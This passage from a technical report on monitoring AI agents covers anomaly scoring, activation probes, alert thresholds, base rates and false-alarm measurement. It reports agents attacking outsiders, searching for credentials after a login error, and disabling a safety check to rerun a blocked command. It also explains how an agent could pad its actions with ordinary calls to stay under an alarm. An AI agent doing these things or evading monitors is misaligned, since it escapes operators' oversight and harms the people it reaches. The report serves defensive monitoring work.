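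The highest of the five signals becomes the score for the call. A large payment that also contains injected text therefore scores at least 0.70, even if the tool is an ordinary one. Moderate warnings from several signals count no more than the strongest of them alone. The point values are only as good as the judgement of whoever chose them, but the scheme works on an agent's first day.

Gao also gives a formula for how much history a monitor needs before its threshold is reliable. Suppose the operator raises an alert whenever a session scores higher than all of m clean, independent sessions. The chance that more than 5% of future clean sessions will trigger an alert is at most 0.95 to the power m, which first falls below 5% at m = 59. If the operator will tolerate false alarms in only 1% of clean sessions, m must be at least 299. Ten attempts at one task count as a single session because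 they aren't independent.

One of Gao's tests had only 23 independent clean examples, so no threshold qualified and the monitor never raised an alert. Gao recorded this as an abstention rather than as zero false alarms. An agent with too little history should likewise be shown as "not scored".

### Relearning without absorbing bad behaviour

Baselines go out of date, and an old one may flag almost everything after the model is upgraded or a new tool is added. Continuously relearning the baseline from recent sessions solves that problem but creates a worse one, because repeated misbehaviour becomes part of the baseline. If an agent starts copying a few customer records every night, the copying will count as normal within weeks.

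There is little experimental evidence on how to relearn an agent's baseline safely, so the following is mostly ordinary statistical caution. The operator should keep a separate baseline for each combination of model and tools. The signed change events in Sharif's AEBA draft would show where one baseline ends and the next begins. Before release, the operator can run the new version on a fixed set of tasks for which proper conduct is known. Someone should read the sessions with unfamiliar sequences of calls, and the operator should start the new baseline from approved sessions only.

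Reading the runs matters because the new model may itself be misbehaving. An operator who built a baseline from Mythos 5's runs in UK AISI's July exercise without reading them would have set the monitor to treat actions against outsiders in about one session in five as normal.

Once the agent is in use, new sessions can enter the baseline after a delay, for example 30 days, which gives people time to discover an incident. Flagged sessions should wait until a reviewer has cleared them. If they were excluded permanently, the monitor would keep flagging new but legitimate behaviour. Operators can also keep a frozen copy of the baseline and score a sample of current sessions against it every few months, because drift that is too slow to notice from week to week can be obvious over half a year.

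A change of tasks can also cause drift, even without an upgrade. Gao set thresholds that should have produced false alarms in at most 10% of harmless cases, then tried them on new tasks with the same model and code. The false alarm rates were between 18.7% and 20%. Operators therefore need to repeat these checks on a schedule, not just after a release.

### A worked example: adding up surprise

The numbers in this example are invented. A shop uses an AI agent to answer customers' messages. The operator has counted how often each tool call followed each of the others in past sessions and turned the counts into probabilities. For instance, after opening a message, the agent looks up the customer's order 60% of the time.

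The surprise of a step is x = −ln p, where p is the step's probability and ln is the natural logarithm. A step that was certain has a surprise of 0, and each halving of the probability adds about 0.69. The logarithm is convenient because a monitor can then add the surprises of successive steps instead of multiplying their probabilities.

The monitor keeps a running total S for the session and updates it after each step t:

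S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

This is a cumulative sum, a technique that factories have long used to detect when a machine is drifting out of adjustment. The constant k is an allowance for ordinary surprise. When k = 2, any step with a probability above about 0.135 lowers the total, and any less probable step raises it. The operator sets the alarm at 8.

| Step | What the agent does | Probability | Surprise | Running total |
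|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens a message, then looks up the order | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 2 | Sends a reply | 0.7 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 3 | Exports the full customer list | 0.001 | 6.91 | 4.91 |
| 4 | Uploads a file to an outside site | 0.001 | 6.91 | 9.82 |

After the first two steps the sum would be negative, so the formula resets it to 0. The export brings the total to 6.91 − 2 = 4.91, which is below the alarm threshold. The upload adds another 4.91, and the new total of 9.82 exceeds it.

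The reset to zero matters because it stops an agent from building up credit through good behaviour. Without it, a hundred steps like the first one would take the total to about −149, and the agent would then have to take more than 30 steps as rare as the export just to get back to zero.

The total also falls after an isolated rare step, which is usually the right behaviour. Three or four ordinary steps cancel one rare one, so the spacing of the steps affects the result. If the agent exports the list, handles one more message with the same two ordinary calls and then uploads the file, the total peaks at 6.68 and no alarm sounds, although the customers' data is just as exposed. An agent or attacker that knew this could add ordinary calls on purpose.

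**Harm through common steps** does not raise the total, because the table contains only the names of the tools, not what the agent did with them. For example, the agent might look up an order and send a reply, as it does all day, but include another customer's home address in the reply. Both steps are common, so the total stays at 0. It would also stay at 0 if planted instructions changed the account number on an otherwise routine refund.

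The score can miss even a runaway loop. Suppose an agent often repeats a search because results arrive in pages, so the probability that one search follows another is 0.3. Each repeat then has a surprise of 1.20, which is below the allowance, so a thousand identical searches in a row would score 0. A simple limit on repeats would be better at detecting such loops.

The opposite failure is a high score for **rare but proper work**. Once a year the shop's auditors ask for the customer list, and the agent exports it and uploads it to their site. That session also scores 9.82. The sequence of calls doesn't distinguish it from theft, so the reviewer has to look at the request behind it.

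A versatile agent can also set off a false alarm without doing anything unusual. If it always has ten equally likely next steps, each has a probability of 0.1 and a surprise of 2.30. After subtracting k, the total rises by 0.30 a step and reaches the alarm after 27 steps. Coding agents are closer to this case than support agents are. Instead of a fixed k, the operator can subtract the average surprise at each point in the work plus a small margin.

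Some of the other gaps can narrow if the record of each step includes more detail, such as the size of a payment, the number of records or whether a destination is new. But each added detail divides the same history into smaller groups, so more steps look rare only because the baseline has little data on them.

### Detectors that read the whole trace

The surprise score belongs to a family of methods that *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes in a review of 90 studies. Nine of the studies are mainly about detecting anomalies in agents' behaviour. Three of those nine convert the trace into explicit signals, such as the order of actions or the flow of data, and compare them with past runs or a fixed pattern. One looks for parts of the program that keep calling each other while producing similar content, which finds loops better than surprise does.

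The other six use language models to judge the trace against the task, the agent's expected behaviour or safety requirements. This could catch the misdirected reply in the shop example, because a model can detect that the address belongs to someone else. But model review is slower and more expensive, so it often serves as a second check on sessions flagged by a cheaper score.

According to Wang and colleagues, only four of the nine methods can produce their result while the agent is still working. They also warn that shortening a long trace before analysing it may remove the decisive part, which no later step can recover. Reducing a trace to a table of tool-call probabilities is an extreme case of this.

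A detector could learn more directly from examples of faulty sessions if enough were available, but research on the relevant failures has been sparse. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers on agent security from 2023 to 2025 and found that only 4.7% dealt with the action layer, which includes tool misuse and sandbox escapes.

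In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created the examples artificially. They started from a public collection of successful agent runs on 13 tasks in mathematics, reasoning, programming, web navigation and "embodied AI", where an agent acts in a physical or simulated setting. A model checked the 37,625 runs and kept the 34,436 it judged logically sound. In each of these, the researchers picked a step, preferably not an early one, and planted a fault there. A strong language model then wrote the rest of the run as it might have continued after the fault. The researchers knew where they had put each fault, so they had the correct answer for every example.

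The planted faults are of three types, in roughly equal numbers:

- **Task failure.** The agent reasons wrongly, or uses the wrong tool or an invalid parameter.
- **Inefficiency.** The agent finishes the task but goes round in a loop or takes a pointless detour.
- **Unwarranted continuation.** The agent carries on although the task has become impossible or is already complete.

This produced 31,742 faulty runs, and Liu and colleagues paired each with its fault-free original. Human reviewers checked a sample of 500 and agreed with the labelled fault type in 96.2% of cases and the labelled location in 94.5%. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model that is cheap to run, on this data. The resulting detector, TrajAD, classifies a run as normal or faulty and identifies the first faulty step. It would check an agent at regular intervals, so that the agent could return to the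 point just before the fault instead of starting again.

Liu and colleagues held back a tenth of the data for testing and compared TrajAD with four small general-purpose models without special training. In the table, precision is the share of flagged runs that were faulty, and recall is the share of faulty runs that the model flagged. Macro-F1 combines the two and weights sound and faulty runs equally.

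| Model | Precision | Recall | Macro-F1 | Fault located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 67.8% | 28.5% | 30.7% | 3.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 68.6% | 64.7% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.2% | 69.6% | 67.9% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.1% | 69.0% | 70.4% | 5.5% |
| TrajAD | 82.9% | 82.5% | 81.8% | 53.8% |

The gain in detection is useful, and the gain in locating the fault is very large. A fault counted as located only if the model gave the exact step number and a description at least loosely similar to the true one. Using a larger model or more training data did not help much in these tests. A fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, which has twice as many parameters as TrajAD, reached a macro-F1 of only 79.0%, and TrajAD did better when trained on 50,000 examples (85.3%) than on the full set.

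Liu and colleagues also tested TrajAD in an unfamiliar field. They trained a version without embodied-AI tasks and evaluated it only on those tasks. Its macro-F1 was 83.1%, almost equal to the 83.8% of a version trained on them, but it located 38.3% of the faults, compared with the other version's 52.5%.

Liu and colleagues go too far when they conclude that general-purpose models fail at locating errors "regardless of model scale", because the largest model in their comparison had eight billion parameters. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable than any of the four they compared. TrajAD also misjudged around one test run in six. That error rate is tolerable in a test where half the runs are faulty, but in real use, where hardly any runs are faulty, it would overwhelm a reviewer with false alarms.

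Artificial errors represent real misbehaviour quite well in the case of runaway loops, since a planted loop is much like a real one. Unwarranted continuation also has a real counterpart in the Anthropic incident where the target was unreachable.

But the planted faults are mostly mistakes, and none of the three types includes deception, data theft or an attack on an outsider. The worst incidents of 2026 involved few mistakes of that kind. In Mythos 5's attack on the GitHub project, for example, the actions were consistent with each other and served the model's goal, so a detector trained to detect flawed reasoning, wasted steps and failures to stop might flag few of them.

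TrajAD may also have partly learned to recognise text written by a particular language model, rather than faults. That model wrote the ending of every faulty run, while the sound runs kept their original endings. The test on unfamiliar tasks does not settle this, because its faulty runs were produced the same way. A good control would be to have the same model rewrite the endings of sound runs without planting a fault.

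Liu and colleagues found one such shortcut in early trials. Models could score about 71.5% for naming the right step while often failing to identify what was wrong with it, so the final measure also requires a description of the fault. If models can guess where a fault is without understanding it, the planting process has probably left clues that a real incident would not contain.

METR's 44 catalogued cases of real incidents are far too few to train a detector on, but testing TrajAD on them would give good evidence of whether its performance carries over to real incidents.

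### Scores from inside the model

An operator who can record a model's activations can also compute scores from them. Each layer produces a long list of activations, and an activation probe turns such a list into a probability. To build a probe, researchers collect activations from many examples with known answers and find a weight for each number in the list, so that the weighted sum tends to be high for one answer and low for the other.

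In a small invented example, three activations of 1.2, 0.4 and 0.6 have weights of 2, −1 and 0.5. The weighted sum is 2.4 − 0.4 + 0.3 = 2.3. Adding a constant of −1 gives 1.3, which the logistic function converts to 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. A real probe does the same with thousands of numbers, which takes very little computation compared with running the model. In Gao's measurements, capturing one layer's activations added no detectable delay when the model handled one request at a time and 0.067% when it handled eight.

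Barclays has built a research system of this kind. Mannix (2026) reported on it for the trade publication Risk.net in October, in *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue*. The underlying work appears to be *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026), a paper by two of the bank's analysts. It describes a monitor that reads a model's activations just before each action and predicts whether the agent needs a tool at that point and whether its next tool call carries low, medium or high risk.

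The system averages the activations over the last 32 tokens (words or parts of words) before the action, at several layers of the model. It then passes them through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that converts them into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each nonzero number ideally corresponds to a recognisable idea, such as passwords. The two probes take this list as input. Tatsat and Shater trained the probes on records of agents calling tools, from an NVIDIA dataset, and tested them on two open models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B.

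The tool-need probe was right 75.3% of the time on GPT-OSS and 71.4% on Gemma. Its most interesting use is to catch calls that the agent should have made but didn't, since these leave no entry in a log. In a replay of 760 episodes, GPT-OSS skipped 34.2% of the tool calls it needed, and the probe flagged about three quarters of those.

The tool-risk probe has higher accuracy, at 90.3% on GPT-OSS and 88.5% on Gemma, but accuracy can mislead here because most tool calls are low-risk. Always answering "low" would have been right for 876 of the 987 calls in the GPT-OSS test, or 88.8%. The share of high-risk calls caught is more informative, and it was roughly 70% for both models (49 of 69 on GPT-OSS and 61 of 89 on Gemma).

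Tatsat and Shater assigned the risk levels by keywords in the tools' names. Reading and searching are low-risk, creating a file is medium-risk, and sending an email or running a command is high-risk. Replying to a waiting customer by email therefore counts as high-risk, while reading a file that the agent shouldn't open counts as low-risk. The software that passes an agent's calls to its tools could look up the same rating in a list before running each call. The test data contained no agents labelled as rogue, so the results don't measure how well the system would detect one.

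Probes that worked directly on the raw activations did better than those that used the autoencoder's longer list of ideas. On the same kind of data, they scored 81.8% against 75.3% for tool need on GPT-OSS and 94.0% against 90.3% for tool risk. Tatsat and Shater keep the autoencoder because it gives an auditor some indication of what set off a warning. This works well on Gemma, where the strongest signals of risk have labels such as "usernames, passwords, authentication". On GPT-OSS the labels include "motivation / overcoming challenges", which would not help an auditor much.

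When Tatsat and Shater applied the probes to a different set of tools without retraining, the tool-need probe still agreed with the correct answer in 87.7% of cases on GPT-OSS and 77.7% on Gemma, but the tool-risk probe agreed in fewer than half of cases. In one simulated trading session, it rated all five steps high-risk, including looking up the account's details. Changing an agent's tools therefore seems to require recalibrating the probes, just as it requires a new baseline.

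Gao tested probes in a setting closer to real misbehaviour. An agent built on Qwen2.5-7B read a tool result containing planted instructions, and the probe had to predict, before the agent's next action, whether it would follow them. Given one attempt in which the agent followed the instructions and one in which it did not, one version of the probe scored the first higher 92% of the time. But at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%, that version caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions.

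A good average ranking is weak evidence that a score will work as an alarm. Suppose there are 100 harmless sessions and 10 bad ones, and eight of the harmless sessions score highest, followed by all 10 bad ones. Every bad session outscores 92 of the 100 harmless ones, so the average ranking looks excellent. But a threshold that allows only five false alarms would miss every bad session, because it has to sit among the top eight scores.

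Another version of the probe, which Gao had chosen in advance as the main one, caught two of the 38 at the same setting. A monitor that used only the visible text and other recorded information also caught two. These results don't establish that probes fail in general, because they come from one small model and one type of attack, and the test had fewer than the 40 cases Gao had set as a minimum. On an easier task, recognising high-stakes requests, activations helped a lot. At the 5% setting, text alone caught 37.8% of them, activations alone caught 50.0%, and the two together caught 64.2%.

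Gao points out that a model computes its activations from the text in front of it, so an ideal reader of the same text could in principle do as well as any probe of those activations. Real readers are not ideal, and a probe may extract a signal faster or with less compute. Activations are therefore useful to operators who have access to them, but those who rent a model are not necessarily missing information that no other method could recover.

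An operator with several scores has to put them on a common scale, because a surprise total of 9.82 and a probe's probability of 0.8 are not comparable. One way is to replace each score with the fraction of clean sessions that score at least as high. If 2 clean sessions in 1,000 reach a surprise total of 9.82 and 50 in 1,000 reach 0.8 on the probe, the surprise total is the stronger warning. Alerting on whichever score is most extreme is simple, but each added score adds false alarms. Two independent scores that each flag 1% of clean sessions will together flag almost 2%.

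## Setting the alert threshold when misbehaviour is rare

An operator turns a risk score into alerts by choosing a threshold and sending every session that scores above it to a reviewer. Nearly all agent sessions are harmless, so a monitor that rarely makes mistakes can still produce alerts that are almost all false. Four quantities are involved:

- **Detection rate (d):** the share of bad sessions that the monitor flags.
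- **False-positive rate (f):** the share of harmless sessions that the monitor flags.
- **Base rate (b):** the share of all sessions that are bad.
- **Precision:** the share of flagged sessions that are bad.

The first three determine the precision. Among N sessions, b × N are bad, and the monitor flags d × b × N of them. The other (1 − b) × N are harmless, and it flags f × (1 − b) × N of those. Dividing the bad flagged sessions by all the flagged sessions cancels N:

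precision = (d × b) / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

Bayes' rule converts the probability that a bad session raises an alert into the probability that an alert comes from a bad session.

Suppose a company's agents run 1,000,000 sessions a month, of which 100 are bad, and the monitor has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It catches 90 of the bad sessions and wrongly flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Precision is 90 out of 10,089, or 0.9%. At three minutes an alert, review takes about 504 hours a month, which is full-time work for three people. If the false-positive rate were 0.01% and the detection rate stayed the same, there would be about 100 false alerts, precision would be about 47%, and review would take less than ten hours.

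In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Stefan Axelsson calculated what share of alarms would be real for software that searches a network's logs for break-ins. The fallacy is to judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and ignore how rare the event is. Axelsson assumed a small network with a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, it would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be real. Axelsson concluded that the performance of such detectors depends much more on how well they suppress false alarms than on how well they recognise intrusions.

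The base rate of misbehaviour varies enormously between settings. In UK AISI's July exercise, 10 of 122 runs were bad, so a monitor that caught 90% of bad runs and flagged 1% of good ones would have had a precision of 89%. In the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched, the four incidents spanned seven runs. The same monitor would have raised about 760,000 false alerts there for each true one, although the seven runs exclude milder misbehaviour, which is surely more common.

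### What a stricter threshold gives up

The 47% figure holds only if the monitor still catches 90% of bad sessions after the operator raises the threshold. It usually catches fewer, because the scores of bad and harmless sessions overlap. Some bad sessions look only slightly odd, and a threshold that excludes all but 1 in 10,000 harmless sessions will also exclude many of these bad ones.

The next table continues the example with invented scores. Both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, spaced so that a threshold with a 1% false-positive rate gives 90% detection.

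| False-positive rate | Detection rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision | Monthly review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 504 hours |
| 0.1% | 70% | 70 | 1,000 | 6.5% | 53 hours |
| 0.01% | 46% | 46 | 100 | 31% | 7 hours |
| 0.001% | 26% | 26 | 10 | 72% | 2 hours |

Moving from the first row to the third halves the detection rate, and precision reaches 31% instead of 47%. Results with real scores could easily be worse, because bell curves contain very few extreme values, whereas real agents take rare but legitimate actions, such as the shop agent's yearly export for the auditors. A second, more careful check of flagged sessions can recover part of the loss.

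Research papers often summarise a detector by its area under the curve, or AUC. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad session scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Gao's probe looked good on this kind of average ranking but failed as an alarm. The monitor in the table has an AUC of 99.5%, yet none of its four settings is entirely satisfactory. An operator with a million sessions can only use thresholds that keep the false-positive rate below about 1%.

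A detector with a high AUC can still produce mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) report that one of their detectors had an AUC of 87.9%. With attacks in 2% of sessions, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one.

They also tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor from Meta in which a language model judges whether each of an agent's actions serves the user's request. On recorded sessions from AgentDojo, a public test of planted instructions, its AUC was 93.0% with Llama 3.3 70B and 93.4% with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Despite the similar AUCs, under the monitor's own alert rule the Llama version flagged 17.3% of harmless sessions and the Claude version 3.8%, so the Llama version would have given a reviewer more than four times as many false alarms. At a 2% attack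 rate, precision would be 9.6% with Llama and 32.0% with Claude.

Precision figures from test sets are also an unreliable guide to precision in deployment, because test sets contain far more bad sessions than real use does. In the eleven published evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a precision of 97% to 99%, but 144 of its 165 test runs were failures, so flagging every run would have given a precision of 87%. The paper notes that no real deployment has such a failure rate.

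### Costs, hours and tired reviewers

An operator can choose between thresholds by comparing the review cost of each additional catch with the cost of a missed incident. If a reviewer costs €60 an hour, a three-minute review costs €3. In the table, loosening the false-positive rate from 0.01% to 0.1% adds 924 alerts and catches 24 more bad sessions, at about €115 per additional catch. Loosening it again to 1% adds 9,019 alerts and catches another 20, at about €1,350 per additional catch. The last step is worthwhile if a missed incident costs the company more than €1,350 on average.

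The cost of a miss should include only the harm that an alert would have prevented. If a payment goes out overnight and a reviewer reads the alert the next morning, catching it saves much less than the full amount.

A false alarm takes time to read, and the response to it may also interrupt good work. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) calculates the break-even precision for a monitor that interrupts a model's reasoning when it detects a possible error. For one small model, at least 56% of the interruptions had to be justified, because the others often derailed correct reasoning. In another case, the monitor could still improve the results even if more than 70% of its interruptions were unjustified.

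The threshold often depends on how many hours reviewers have, rather than on the cost calculation. *Structural Baselines Matter* recommends choosing the threshold from the number of alerts the team can handle, which requires no examples of misbehaviour. A team with 60 hours a month can read 1,200 three-minute alerts, so the operator scores an ordinary month of sessions and sets the threshold just below the 1,200th highest score. If the cost calculation favours a lower threshold, that is a reason to hire more reviewers.

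The hours available for human review can be very few compared with the volume of traffic. According to Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of internal agent activity a week, and after automated filtering people read about 50 of them. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) likewise describes human reviewers at AI labs as handling tens of cases a week.

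These calculations assume that reviewers check every alert with equal care, which they don't. Axelsson thought a security officer would stop taking alarms seriously once about half of them were false, and considered even that estimate generous. The estimate was based on studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and ships, because nobody had done the experiment in computer security.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that comes close. Claude Code is a coding agent that can ask its user for permission before each risky action. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with it, and once in each session the text of a permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

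The testers were not working on their own code, so they may have cared less than a real developer would. The people who reached 50 requests may also have differed from those who didn't. Anthropic published the result to support replacing such requests with an automatic check. Even so, a refusal rate of 5% for clearly dangerous commands is so low that the problem would still be serious after a large correction.

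Alert fatigue can change which threshold is better. Suppose reviewers recognise 90% of the bad sessions they see when alerts are few, but only 60% when there are ten times as many alerts. In the table's example, they would then recognise 63 incidents at the 0.1% setting but only 54 at the looser 1% setting, which would also require nine times as much reviewing.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is expensive and acting on none makes the system useless, and it proposes policies for how long to wait before responding. Waiting is suitable when an agent is doing something odd but reversible, but not when it is about to send money.

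### Thresholds for different agents

A single threshold for every agent wastes review time, because a missed incident costs far more with some agents than with others. If a review costs €3 and a missed incident costs €300, a session is worth reviewing when the chance that it contains an incident exceeds about 1%. If a missed incident costs €300,000, the threshold drops to about 1 in 100,000.

Suppose 50,000 of the million monthly sessions belong to agents that can make payments. The operator could set a false-positive rate of 1% for those sessions and 0.05% for the rest. That produces 500 + 475 = 975 false alerts, compared with 1,000 at a uniform rate of 0.1%. With the scores from the table, the detection rate rises from 70% to 90% for the payment agents and falls from 70% to 62% for the others.

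The alert threshold should depend on what an agent could reach, including through a command line or a stored password, rather than on what it usually does. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a version of this rule for single actions. File reads and searches skip the classifier because they change nothing. Edits to files inside the project also skip it because developers can review them in the project's version history. Shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services all go to the classifier.

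A rough scale is enough to rate the harm from missed misbehaviour. In a later study of flagged sessions, Anthropic graded harm from 0 to 10, where 0 was something reversible such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 was deleting rows from a live database, and 10 was leaking a company's entire source code. Severity can also decide the order in which people read alerts. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) ranks detected failures this way, using a method adapted from safety-critical industries.

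### Why harmless agent sessions raise alerts

Some causes of false alarms are peculiar to agents, and an operator who recognises them can remove many alerts without raising the threshold.

**New tasks and tools** are probably the most common. Abbasi and colleagues imitated unfamiliar tools by hiding tool names from detectors trained on them. With every name hidden, one detector's false-positive rate rose from 19% to 66%. A second detector, which uses the order of calls, went from 4.5% to 74% because its training had included no unknown tools. Retraining it with a random fifth of the tool names hidden, a simple precaution for anyone training a detector, kept its false-positive rate between 5% and 7%.

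A new field of work can raise or lower scores. Another of their detectors, which reads the full text of each step, wrongly flagged 0.1% of sessions in familiar fields but 10.6% in web tasks that it had not trained on. In banking, its detection rate fell to 35%. A drop like that is more dangerous than extra false alarms because nobody complains about missing alerts. Either a rise or a fall in the number of alerts is a reason to check the threshold.

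After a model update, a monitor that still uses the old baseline can flag almost everything. These alerts start at the time of the update and resemble one another, so a reviewer can group them and read a sample from each group instead of dismissing them all.

**Retries after faults** look suspicious because a blocked agent repeats calls and tries other routes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a sudden jump in an agent's error rate can mean its inputs have changed. If twenty agents start failing in the same minute, the likely cause is a fault in a service they all use.

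When an agent meets an error, a monitor can ignore a few retries of a permitted call, but it should flag an agent that looks for more access or disables a safeguard. In one case of such overreach from Anthropic's internal log, an agent met a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. In another, a release command failed a safety check, and the agent ran it again with the check switched off.

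Legitimate security work is the hardest to distinguish from an attack, because an agent that tests a company's defences scans machines and tries passwords just as an intruder does. AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic agent sessions that Abbasi and colleagues used, includes harmless sessions designed to resemble attacks. The detector with an AUC of 87.9% flagged 39% of these, compared with 12% of ordinary harmless sessions. With attacks in 2% of sessions, its precision was 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they all resembled attacks. Cloudflare's anomaly detection has a similar difficulty with API traffic.

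Exempting all security work from monitoring would have hidden the incidents at UK AISI and Anthropic, which all happened during authorised security exercises. A narrower exemption is safer. The operator can record the exercise's targets and its start and end times, suppress alerts about attacks on those targets during that period, and still raise an alert if the agent contacts anything else.

### Published false-alarm rates are few

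Very few organisations published false-positive rates for agent monitors in 2025 and 2026, and hardly any of the figures come from real work. The table adds the precision each monitor would have if 1 in 10,000 of the items it checks were bad.

| Monitor | Harmless items tested | False-positive rate | Detection rate | Precision at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode (Anthropic) | Real tool calls by staff | 0.4% | 83% | 2% |
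| AlignmentCheck on Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Abbasi and colleagues) | AgentDojo sessions | 3.8% | 88% | 0.2% |
| The same | AgentDrift sessions | 31.3% | 87% | 0.03% |
| AlignmentCheck on Llama 3.3 70B (Abbasi and colleagues) | AgentDojo sessions | 17.3% | 90% | 0.05% |
| The same | AgentDrift sessions | 22.1% | 85% | 0.04% |

Anthropic's figure is the most useful because it comes from 10,000 actual tool calls, but it is a rate per call, while the others are rates per session. If errors were independent, a session in which the classifier checked 100 calls would have a 33% chance of at least one false alarm. Errors probably cluster in certain sessions, so the true chance is likely to be lower. The AgentDrift figures are somewhat harsh because 27% of the harmless sessions in that test were look-alikes.

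Other published numbers are flag or block rates, which are easy to mistake for false-positive rates. Anthropic's monitors flag 100,000 transcripts each week, which is one or two in every thousand according to Pistillo and colleagues, but nobody has reported how many of those flags were wrong. At Gusto, a company that uses Claude Code, about 10% of sessions have a blocked action, and some of those blocks were presumably correct. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) points out that block rates are not error rates, and that measuring error rates requires examples with known answers or an independent judgement of a sample.

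Small tests can't show whether a monitor's false alarm rate is low enough when misbehaviour is rare. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) reports no false alarms in 50 harmless dialogues for each of four case studies. Even pooled, zero false alarms in 200 dialogues is compatible with a true rate of 1.5%, or 15,000 false alerts in a million sessions. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor that ran on a working agent system for 12 days and raised no alerts. Precision is undefined when there are no alerts, so the paper rightly doesn't report it.

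Current monitors are too inaccurate even at a generous base rate of misbehaviour. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tested whether language models can predict an unethical action before an agent takes it, and assumed a base rate of 8%. No model caught at least 75% of the bad cases while reaching a precision of 70%.

### Measuring error rates with few true cases

Operators therefore have to measure their own monitors. The false-positive rate is the easier one to estimate. Nearly all sessions are harmless, so the rate is close to the number of false alerts divided by the number of sessions. If the monitor raises 10,089 alerts in a million sessions and a reviewer finds that 198 out of 200 randomly chosen alerts are false, about 9,988 of the alerts are false, and the rate is about 1%.

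That estimate depends on the reviewer's verdicts being correct. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that automated monitors flagged some flawed training environments (the simulated tasks on which a model practises), but human reviewers dismissed some of these flags as false positives, which kept the flawed environments in use longer. A second person should re-read a sample of dismissed alerts without knowing the first verdict.

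The detection rate is harder to measure because nobody knows how many bad sessions the monitor missed. One way to estimate it is to stage misbehaviour in an isolated copy of the system, mix those traces with ordinary ones, and count how many of the staged traces the monitor flags.

A monitor that catches all 30 cases of misbehaviour in a test could still have a true miss rate of nearly 10%. If the true miss rate is r and the cases are independent, the chance of no misses is (1 − r)³⁰, which is still 5% when r is 9.5%. When a test has no misses, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. The operator therefore needs about 300 cases without a miss to show that the miss rate is below 1%.

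The limits are wider still for each kind of misbehaviour. Thirty cases split evenly among the five targets (planted instructions, stolen credentials, overreach, runaway loops and concealment) give six each, and catching all six is compatible with a miss rate of 39%. When some cases are missed, the true miss rate could be higher or lower than the measured one. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 30%.

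Planted cases can also be easier than real ones. The same classifier missed only 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data. The two sets contain different kinds of misbehaviour, so the comparison isn't exact, but it is a reason not to assume that the miss rate on synthetic cases will hold in real use. It helps if people who did not build the monitor write the test cases and base some of them on real incidents.

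Reviewers need testing too, because an alert that a person wrongly dismisses is also a miss. Pistillo and colleagues propose inserting flawed proposals from AI agents among the decisions that people have to approve, and counting how many of the flawed ones are rejected. An operator can do the same with alerts by adding a few planted cases to the review queue each week. If the monitor flags 90% of bad sessions and reviewers recognise 80% of those, the combined detection rate is 72%.

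Reviewers can audit random unflagged sessions to look for misbehaviour that nobody thought to plant. This works well for common problems. If agents copy data they shouldn't in 2% of sessions and the monitor never flags it, a reviewer who reads 300 random sessions has a 99.8% chance of finding at least one of these sessions.

Small samples of unflagged sessions are nearly useless for estimating how many rare problems were missed. In the example at the start, 10 bad sessions remain among 989,911 unflagged ones. A reviewer who reads 300 of those will almost certainly find nothing, and could conclude only that fewer than 1% of the unflagged sessions are bad. That would allow for up to 9,900 missed sessions, although the month contained only 100 bad ones in total.

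Reviewers can learn more in the same hours by reading more of the sessions just below the threshold, where missed cases are most likely, and weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. If 2,000 sessions lie in that band and a reviewer finds one bad session among 200 chosen at random, the best estimate is ten in the whole band. One case is a weak basis for an estimate, but it gives the operator a real example of what the monitor misses. Some of the audit should still cover the lowest scores, because misbehaviour made up entirely of common steps will fall there.

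## Adding a second, more careful check

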